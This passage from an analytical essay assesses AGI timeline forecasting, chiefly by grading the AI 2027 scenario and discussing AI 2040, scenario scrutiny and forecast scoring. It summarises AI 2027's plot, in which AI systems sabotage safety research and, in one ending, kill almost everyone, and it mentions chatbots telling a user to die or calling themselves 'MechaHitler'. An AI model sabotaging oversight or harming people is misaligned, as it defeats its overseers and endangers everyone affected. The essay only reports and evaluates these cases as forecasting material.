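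An organiser cannot keep every outlying view, because some are simply mistaken and planners can prepare for only a few futures. A workable rule is to keep a view if taking it seriously would change the decision. The two engineers' flood passes this test, because a weight of only 11 percent on their view would justify the higher wall. It would fail if the wall cost 30 more, because the threshold would then be 30 percent.

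### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

In their 2020 article, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting so that each would correct the other's weakness. Planners would write their scenarios as usual, then turn the early signs of each one into questions with deadlines. A crowd of forecasters would estimate probabilities for these questions and revise them as news arrived. Policymakers would receive "both a range of conceivable futures and regular updates" on which one was likely to emerge.

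Suppose an agency has two scenarios for a rival country's AI industry. In one, the country learns to make advanced chips, and in the other it goes on importing them. The planners choose a question about whether a certain factory will open by the end of next year. They think this is 90 percent likely in the first scenario and 20 percent likely in the second. The crowd says 62 percent. If *w* is the probability of the first scenario, then

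0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.62,

so *w* is 60 percent. If the crowd's forecast falls to 41 percent a month later, *w* falls to 30 percent. The planners can make this change long before anyone knows whether the factory will open.

The calculation assumes that the two scenarios cover every possibility and that the planners' 90 and 20 percent are about right, but it also partly tests those assumptions. If the crowd's forecast were 10 percent, no mixture of the two scenarios could produce that figure, and the planners would know that they had misjudged one scenario or missed a third. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, the method that RAND and Metaculus built on the proposal, includes a similar step, in which planners reconsider their scenarios when the answer to a question is surprising. They would then brief policymakers in time for the next round of planning.

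The division of labour should reduce two of the conflicts. The forecasters do not need to attend the workshop, so its stories are less likely to inflate their probabilities, and they may have no stake in the policy. But publishing the results could still change what governments do, so the planners would have to make some of the questions conditional on policy. The method is also hard to apply to large questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to link broad scenarios to crowd forecasts in a pilot called Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* quotes a warning by Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic that questions precise enough to score cannot be "big" ones. The planners therefore have to use their own judgment to connect a forecast about a factory to the question of who will lead in AI.

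Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public contributed forecasts before RAND closed the programme. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* explains how intelligence analysts can fit forecasts into the techniques they already use. These projects show that organisations can run the combined method, but not that it leads to better decisions.

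RAND and Metaculus call their version exploratory, and neither has reported a controlled test of it. The closest evidence is the Good Judgment Project's experiment, which found that training in both imagination and arithmetic improved forecasts over a few months. It did not test whether planners' scenarios lead forecasters to ask better questions. An agency could run a test by giving the same problem to several planning teams, showing the crowd's forecasts to only some of them, and checking a year or two later which teams had prepared for what happened.

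## AI 2027 and AI 2040: one team, two aims

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written two long scenarios about the future of AI. AI 2027, published in April 2025, tries to predict that future, and AI 2040, published in July 2026, recommends one. Four people worked on both. The group has also graded AI 2027 twice and revised its forecasts every few months, so outsiders can follow what happened to the prediction after it became famous and its writers began to argue for a policy.

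### What AI 2027 set out to do

The *AI 2027* team says its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, it adds that it is not mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team made its claims concrete and numerical so that people could check years later who had been right, and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

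Eli Lifland, one of the writers, described broader aims in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP released in August 2026, some months after it was recorded. He thought nobody had written a plausible account of AI progress all the way to superintelligence, and he wanted to give people something specific to dispute. He also expected a story to reach more readers than an abstract argument and to make the subject feel more urgent. The team was therefore trying to change how people think as well as to be accurate.

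AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2026 its AI systems help its researchers improve algorithms 50 percent faster than they could without AI. Early in 2027 China steals the company's best model and catches up to within a few months. During 2027, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best people at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the committee decides to carry on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and the American systems turn out to share human goals.

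The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

A forecast would normally have one ending, and the team thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added a second ending to show what success would require, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write an ending with a slowdown much longer than a few months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic.

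### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 is named for the year in which the team thought AGI most likely to arrive. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that its median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than into the past. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 25 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 45 percent in later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2028, and she sees a 65 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

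The writers held different views. In a comment on the blog post *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he thought there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower.

The team was also more confident in some parts of the story than in others. It based the chapters on 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends are a poor guide from 2027, when AI in the story starts to speed up its own development. The team thought the takeoff it described could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower. A real takeoff lasting anywhere from ten weeks to five years would therefore not contradict the scenario, which makes takeoff speed one of the hardest parts to prove wrong.

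### Detail against likelihood

Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that a vague scenario is more likely to be true than a detailed one. The team accepted a lower chance of being right so that it could make specific claims that people could examine. On the largest questions, such as how fast AI would improve and whether it would turn against people, the team tried to choose what it thought most likely, then filled in many details it considered improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. He also thinks AI systems with the wrong goals would be less than 50 percent likely to kill everyone, so he did not expect the last step of the race ending even if the earlier steps came true.

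Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have solved the problem. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who goes month by month will always leave it out, because it is 97 percent likely not to happen. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 percent. Choosing the most likely outcome each month therefore produces a future that is too uneventful. Lifland suspects that the team should have included more surprises, but he expected critics to pick on any it chose, since each one would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

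Readers who grade the scenario detail by detail will therefore penalize it for surprises that a realistic story needs. Broader questions, such as whether governments become much more involved in AI, test what the team was trying to get right.

### How the team graded itself

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the pace of real events with the pace in AI 2027. If a development predicted to take four months takes eight, it is moving at 50 percent of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65 percent, and the team thought most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

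| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Much larger than any before it | Probably none much larger than that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025 |
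| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Rising from an already noticeable level | Behind, mainly because the team now thinks the starting level was lower |

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey made a similar mistake about SWE-bench Verified, but underestimated AI companies' revenue much more.

The grade for coding depends heavily on the comparison used. METR's measure of the software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the team's forecasting model that matched the scenario. It was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown by a steeper curve that the team had published earlier, in a graph that contained an error.

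The team also averaged its grades by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. It preferred the category average because computing power dominates the list of individual predictions, and the team is mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, but the choice greatly affects any forecast based on the grade. In the scenario, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace gives new dates.

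| Way of combining the grades | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result by category | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| The team's headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same events can therefore imply a takeoff starting anywhere within an 11-month range. The team thought even its headline dates were too early because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. Adjusting for this moved its estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

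Some of the predictions without numbers were easy to get right. The team admits that its description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was already true when it published the scenario. Other predictions were hard to grade. The scenario predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The team left open whether the prediction had failed, because it covered only behaviour that users did not encourage, and Grok's seems to have been partly encouraged and partly spontaneous.

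When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. The rise from the earlier grade does not show exactly how much progress sped up, because the team had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped old ones, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been a clear miss, and computing power for late 2025, where progress had mostly kept up. Dropping the first would raise the grade and dropping the second would lower it. The largest error was about public attention to AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, and the team wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It may be right, but people are more likely to question a measure when the result goes against them.

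In the August grading, the team also identified a failure that the percentage doesn't show. In the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80 percent of new AI chips to a single site. The team concluded that this had probably not happened. The chapter's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American ones was close to a measured gap of about seven months. But the government's decisions matter more to the rest of the story than the size of that gap, because fear of China makes the committee reluctant to slow down.

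### Grades from outside the team

Outsiders using different methods have reached broadly similar verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that almost everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late, but noted that these predictions were the easiest to check.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by one person in Hamburg who uses AI agents to collect the evidence, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of the 53, or 51 percent, were on track or better. That share falls to 26 percent if only confirmed predictions count, and rises to 87 percent if the 22 emerging or not yet testable predictions are left out. The tracker also reports that most predictions about AI abilities were running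 late, while several about security and government involvement were early.

The forecasting company FutureSearch is a useful judge of AI 2027 because it helped write the original timelines forecast and was the most cautious contributor. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters says that a story is hard to score for accuracy, and instead compares passages from the scenario with actual events.

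One comparison between AI 2027 and later events is convincing. In the scenario, training an AI system to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a preview of its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. The scenario had described specifically how AI would gain hacking skills, and its leading company also kept a powerful model to itself.

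Another parallel is weaker. In the scenario, the Department of Defense quietly gives the leading company more work, and people who sympathise with AI safety later lose their influence or their jobs. In reality, the Pentagon publicly fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits the company refused to drop, and labelled it a "supply chain risk" until a judge blocked the decision. This public fight is close to the opposite of the quiet partnership in the story, though FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. A reader who looks for parallels in a long and detailed scenario will usually find some. FutureSearch itself changed its forecast only slightly, moving its median date for a "superhuman coder" from 2032 to 2031. The term means an AI system that is as good as an AI company's best engineer at any coding task, but much faster and cheaper.

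The scenario was most clearly too cautious about revenue. According to Todd, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but notes that it showed its writers' most likely path, which was faster than their median.

### The argument over the timelines model

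The scenario came with a separate mathematical forecast of when AI would automate coding. In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, published a long critique of the forecast. Part of the forecast extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length in less than four years.

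titotal objected that neither theory nor data justified such a curve, and that its result barely depended on how good AI was to begin with. The arithmetic bears out the second point. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an AI system that starts with 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, after 28 months. A system that starts with 15-second tasks is 60 times less capable on this measure, but reaches the same point after 36 months, only eight months later. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would be almost 27 months behind.

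Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted its model in response. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already led him to problems in the model. Lifland accepted that the forecast had some errors but thought titotal was too dismissive of the value of such forecasts. He was right to separate the errors from the value of forecasting, since a bad equation does not make forecasting worthless. But this does not fully answer the criticism, because a mathematical model can make a guess look better supported than it is.

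The team's later work suggests that the criticism identified an important problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. When it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, his own median was 2030, and he later judged that 2030 looked more accurate.

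By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of making the forecast, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. It said that experts disagree strongly about whether METR's trend will keep accelerating, and that the answer changes the forecast enormously. The evidence so far does not favour the original model's curve. According to the AI Futures Project, in a typical run of that model that matched the scenario, AI completes tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast six hours for the same date, and in October thought this was on track. Measurement problems alone cannot explain a 20-fold gap, although METR's tests do become less reliable as tasks get longer.

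### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then much earlier during 2026. The team forecasts several milestones, so comparing its dates takes care. An *Automated Coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

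| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | His median for AGI is about 2030, and for an Automated Coder late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 |

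*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the spring revision mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the task length an AI must handle to count as an Automated Coder from three years to one.

The November revision followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than its historical rate, which put that part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this much acceleration less than a 4 percent chance. If METR is right, a 4 percent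 forecast would get a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The forecasters do not yet know what their model got wrong.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report shows AI speeding up AI research, but not that this will quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in everything else. People who expect AGI late usually think progress will stall at that step, for example because data from other fields are hard to collect, so they can accept the report without changing their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting.

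These forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as technically possible. The team adopted this condition in August, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions about government action. A pause in AI development would therefore not make the forecasts wrong, but nobody could score them.

In the same November post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in AI development, or at least a substantial slowdown. Because they now want to influence a decision as well as forecast accurately, they have a reason to overstate the danger. Their record is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, since they published later dates throughout 2025 even though this invited ridicule and weakened the case for urgency. But their worry about the risk could still lead them to look harder for evidence of it.

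### How people read it

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027 and was worried about the subject. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. The team had reached a reader with the power to act on its warning, and he saw the same obstacle as the committee in the story.

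Some readers went further and took the scenario as an argument for racing China. In the slowdown ending, the American company can be careful only because it is a few months ahead, so someone could conclude that the United States needs a bigger lead. But in the ending the team thought more likely, racing leads to human extinction. Because the team had declined to recommend anything, readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same story.

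Others suspected a commercial motive. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic reads the scenario mainly as a version of an OpenAI business plan, since at one point the government has rival companies hand over most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The transfer would benefit OpenBrain, but the story does not present the result as good, and a prediction can be plausible even if someone benefits from what it describes.

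The most common complaint was about the title. When Kokotajlo's later dates attracted attention in late 2025, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that a scenario with 2027 in its name needed new branding, or a much more prominent caveat, if its writers now expected 2030. Newspapers that covered the change repeated the view of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies' claims, that the scenario was a work of fiction. Part of the apparent three-year change came from comparing the most likely year at publication, 2027, with the later median, 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by only two years, from 2028 to 2030. Krishnan still had a point, because few people who hear a title will look up whether it refers to a median.

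Lifland agreed on AXRP that the name AI 2027 had focused people on the date more than the team expected. He thought this was mostly good because it convinced many readers that AGI could arrive soon, though some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it was not the median forecast. He also thought that people who entered AI safety through the scenario probably had a clearer idea of how things could go wrong, but no survey of readers before and after has tested that impression.

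His main disappointment was that few people built on the work. Some submitted alternative scenarios, but he found them less exciting than the team had hoped. Without a rival for comparison, the scenario is harder to grade, because a pace of 65 percent means little by itself. Suppose someone had published an equally detailed story in which AI moved at half the speed. The February grade of 65 percent would have been 15 points from the rival and 35 points from the team's scenario. By August the pace was 70 to 90 percent. At the midpoint, 80 percent, the rival would have been 30 points away and the team's scenario 20. Readers would have learned which view of AI was doing better and when that changed.

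### AI 2040 and scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, and nobody builds it until 2040. AI companies make all their research public, so governments can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. The countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests anyone who broke the rules would risk losing their computing centres. The team compares this plan with four others, which represent the main ways the United States might respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence.

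The team does not expect governments to adopt the plan in AI 2040, but it predicts what would follow if they did, so most of the scenario is a conditional forecast. The scenario also gives AI 2027 a new purpose. In 2025 the team presented the slowdown ending of AI 2027 as the more hopeful one, without making a recommendation. In 2026 it described the AI 2027 prediction as a choice between extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and used it to argue for the plan.

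The team chose a story because of a method it calls *scenario scrutiny*. A policy's supporter tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how it succeeds. If the account needs an unlikely event or produces an unwelcome side effect, the writer has found a weakness in the policy. Suppose a minister proposes that governments stop the training of any AI system that shows a dangerous ability. The writer has to settle questions that a speech in favour of the policy could leave out. She has to decide how the government finds out about the ability, since the company runs the tests, and which official can order a halt within days. She also has to describe what a rival country does during the halt and what would allow training to resume.

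The AI Futures Project thinks most proposals for AI policy would fail this test. It also thinks few people apply it, because supporters might expose problems in their own plan and opponents would have to do a lot of work for a small advantage in argument. The team had itself failed to write a realistic long slowdown for its first scenario. Plan A can be read as a second attempt at that ending, with an international agreement providing the time the first attempt lacked.

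The method is better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a plan will work. A success story needs only one possible path, and its writer judges whether each step is plausible. Every step in a long story can look likely even though the whole is improbable. The team's supplements on secret AI projects and on the decline of the deal help, but people who believe in a plan can miss dangers that an opponent would see at once.

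The team asks critics to compare its proposal with the best existing plans, not with an ideal in which nobody has to make hard choices. This is reasonable for someone choosing among complete plans. But an official may only be deciding whether to take one small step, such as funding a way to verify where AI chips are. That official needs to know whether the step is useful even if the rest of the plan never happens.

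### What each scenario can fairly be graded on

| Claim | Fair test |
|---|---|
| AI 2027's figures for 2025 and 2026 | Compare them with what happened |
| Its takeoff in 2027 | See whether takeoff begins that year, remembering that the team gave it less than even odds |
| Its endings | Ask whether one event would plausibly lead to the next |
| AI 2040's agreement in 2029 | Ask whether governments could make and keep it, not whether they do |
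| The effects of that agreement | Compare them with events only if countries sign something similar |
| Its claim that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years | Check by July 2036 |

The result for 2027 will be more informative if takeoff happens than if it does not. Suppose the team gave a 2027 takeoff a 25 percent chance and sceptics gave it 5 percent. The odds should shift towards the team by a factor of five if it happens, but towards the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.95 / 0.75) if it does not, so critics who declared the whole scenario refuted in January 2028 would be claiming too much. The November forecast is much easier to refute. The team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress, and if neither happens that year, it would count heavily against the forecast.

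The new forecast also creates a problem for Plan A. The scenario's agreement comes in 2029, only just in time, but the team now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. The writers chose one timeline because a story needs dates, and they wanted governments to act soon because they did not know how much time was left. Even so, a plan that works only if the crisis does not come before 2029 is less useful than it was in July. The team could use the same method to write a version in which governments have one year to negotiate.

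People can test the rest of Plan A before there is a treaty. Arms-control inspectors, Chinese and American negotiators, and security staff at AI companies could each write a chapter in which their part of the plan fails. If those chapters are easy to write and hard for the team to answer, the plan needs changing, whatever year superintelligence arrives.

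## How to judge scenarios of AGI timelines and takeoff

Readers of AI 2027 reached opposite verdicts partly because they judged it by different standards. Some think a scenario should above all be accurate. RAND's researchers care more about whether it helps governments prepare, and scenario scholars ask whether it is plausible and challenging. Some critics do not think forecasts of AI risk should shape policy at all.

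### Accuracy first

People act on scenarios they believe, so an inaccurate scenario misdirects whoever it persuades. This is a problem for the other aims too, because people can learn, agree on or act on a mistake. On this view, a vivid scenario needs stricter checking than a dull one, because more people will act on it.

Nobody can yet check a predicted date for AGI, but some parts of a scenario are easier to assess. Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence on timelines by how consistent and independent it is. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment, and to the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models. They give a low rating to predictions of a particular year, which have no track record and change a lot when an assumption changes. A scenario writer can therefore have good evidence that AGI is closer than people used to think,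 but very little evidence for a specific year such as 2027 or 2035.

### Preparation first

Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Planners would pick plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which the government is badly prepared, instead of debating exact probabilities. Governments already plan this way for an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, even if they think one is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for a harder scenario often produces tools that also work in an easier one. They still want better forecasts, mainly so that planners know what to watch for and are less likely to be surprised.

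In a footnote, they call Kokotajlo's shift in forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They think it matters more for policy that forecasts of 2050 or later were common five years earlier and that informed estimates have since moved much closer.

### Which decisions depend on three years

A three-year difference changes a decision when a preparation would be ready by the later date but not by the earlier one. In December 2026, the end of 2027 is about one year away and the end of 2030 about four, so the choice between those dates matters for preparations that take between one and four years. The times in this table are rough assumptions.

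| Preparation, if started now | Time needed | Ready by the end of 2027? | Ready by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send outside evaluators into an AI company | 3 months | Yes | Yes |
| Decide who can order an emergency response, and rehearse it | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Hire and train a government team that can test AI systems | 2 years | No | Yes |
| Pass a law on unemployment insurance and set up retraining | 3 years | No | Yes |
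| Build up a new field of research | 6 years | No | No |

RAND's claim holds for the evaluators and the rehearsal, which a government should start now whichever date is right. It also holds for the new field of research, which would come too late either way. It fails for the testing team and the unemployment law, which are among the preparations that Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend. They also write that if AGI arrives within one to four years, governments would have to radically compress much of this work or might be overtaken by events.

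The difference can also decide which version of a policy to buy. Suppose an agency can afford one of two schemes for displaced workers. The full scheme costs 10, takes three years and averts a loss of 100 if it is ready in time. The emergency scheme costs 15, takes six months and averts a loss of 40 on either date, so it is always worth 25. The full scheme is worth 90 if AGI comes at the end of 2030 and loses 10 if AGI comes at the end of 2027. If *p* is the chance of the later date, the full scheme is better when

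100*p* − 10 > 25,

which means when *p* is above 35 percent. An agency that regards 2027 and 2030 as much the same has no way to choose.

Some measures also cannot be sustained for long. If a country could keep up a costly emergency restriction on AI for only two years and started it in 2027, the restriction would end before a danger that arrived in 2030.

The claim that a three-year difference matters little was more reasonable for more distant dates. Moving a forecast from 2047 to 2050 affects only preparations that take between 21 and 24 years, and there are few of those. The difference matters more as the earlier date gets closer, so planners who ignored it when both dates were far off should not keep ignoring it.

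### Plausibility and challenge

Scenario planners usually write several futures, at most one of which can happen, so they need a standard other than matching events. In *Correspondence to what? Coherence to what?* (2003), the psychologist Clare Harries applied to scenarios a distinction from research on human judgment between correspondence, how well a judgment fits the world, and coherence, how well its parts fit together. Readers can check a scenario's coherence as soon as it is published by looking for contradictions, such as a government nationalising AI companies in March and those companies lobbying it as independent firms in June.

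Other scholars look at the effects of scenarios. In *Scenario success criteria*, Bradfield (2012) identified three purposes in the literature: understanding the causes behind events, changing the mindset of an organisation's leaders, and improving its decisions. He found that most advice on achieving them rested on anecdotes. Volkery and Ribeiro (2009) found that governments used scenario planning more to raise issues and open debate than to choose between policies, and that the effects depended heavily on the institution receiving the scenarios.

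Plausibility is a weak test of scenarios when the future is strange. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in 1967 that "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible" (quoted in Bradfield). Most of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 would have found it implausible that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by 2026, so a panel that approved only plausible scenarios would have rejected one that turned out to be right.

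Planners therefore also want a scenario to challenge readers by making them consider something they had ignored. This is hard to achieve. Bradfield watched groups of MBA students write scenarios for an imaginary client and concluded that groups in a hurry tend to rearrange factors they already know about. Challenge also needs a limit, since a far-fetched scenario such as an alien invasion could meet this test. Judges can use plausibility and challenge to reject careless scenarios, but not to decide which of two careful scenarios deserves more money.

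### The case against governing by forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using some of these forecasts in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by counting similar past events, as car insurers do; by calculating it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones; or by offering her own judgment and pointing to her record. They say that only judgment is available for human extinction caused by AI, because there are no similar events and no theory, and that judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put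 it close to zero.

They also argue that a forecaster's record cannot settle the matter, because overstating tiny risks barely worsens their score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it honestly, and the other never reports less than 1 percent. Under the Brier score, judges would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the honest one scored better.

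That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. The tournament had 172, so the objection still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions on people's freedom are legitimate only if the government can explain them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is a weak explanation to give a company that has to stop releasing its models. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) instead recommends aiming for resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm when it comes. Its proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor call many of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. By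 contrast, a policy that tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands can fail if someone steals or leaks one model.

Much of this is persuasive about extinction, but it applies less well to forecasts of what AI will be able to do a year ahead, which judges have scored. A government that cannot estimate a risk also has no grounds for calling a restriction unnecessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on incomplete evidence, although scientists had already measured a hole in the ozone layer.

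The approach also needs forecasts to judge its most disputed policies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures, such as encouraging open releases of AI models, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Whether that is wise depends on how likely superintelligence is and how much warning there would be. They and RAND both want early warning systems and expertise in government, which can be pursued without first settling the dispute.

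### Checking a timeline every year

Judges can score a timeline's milestones as they fall due, long before the date that everybody argues about.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, did this with her own predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January she forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year, on METR's measure. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model managed about 12, and in early March Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She had expected progress to stay close to the old trend, and the check quickly showed her that it was faster.

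The same case shows how imprecise measurements can undermine a yearly check. METR had few very long tasks left to test with, so its 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's range for the end of the year. If December's measurement is equally imprecise, it could fit both her forecast and others far above or below it.

A timeline also needs a definition that nobody can adjust afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She contrasts this with a much earlier point, at which machines could barely keep going without people.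 No company is likely to dismiss its staff as a test, so judges would have to estimate the slowdown, but they would all be estimating the same thing.

Outsiders can do some of the checking with public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A critic who would have chosen other curves could repeat the exercise with those.

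Updating scenarios once a year may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual cycle.

### Why takeoff is harder to check

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how fast the world will change afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but think the physical world will change slowly after it. She proposes measuring the speed of change by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI took over all their scientists' intellectual work. Two years of progress per year would lead to a very different world from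 a hundred, even if AGI arrived on the same day.

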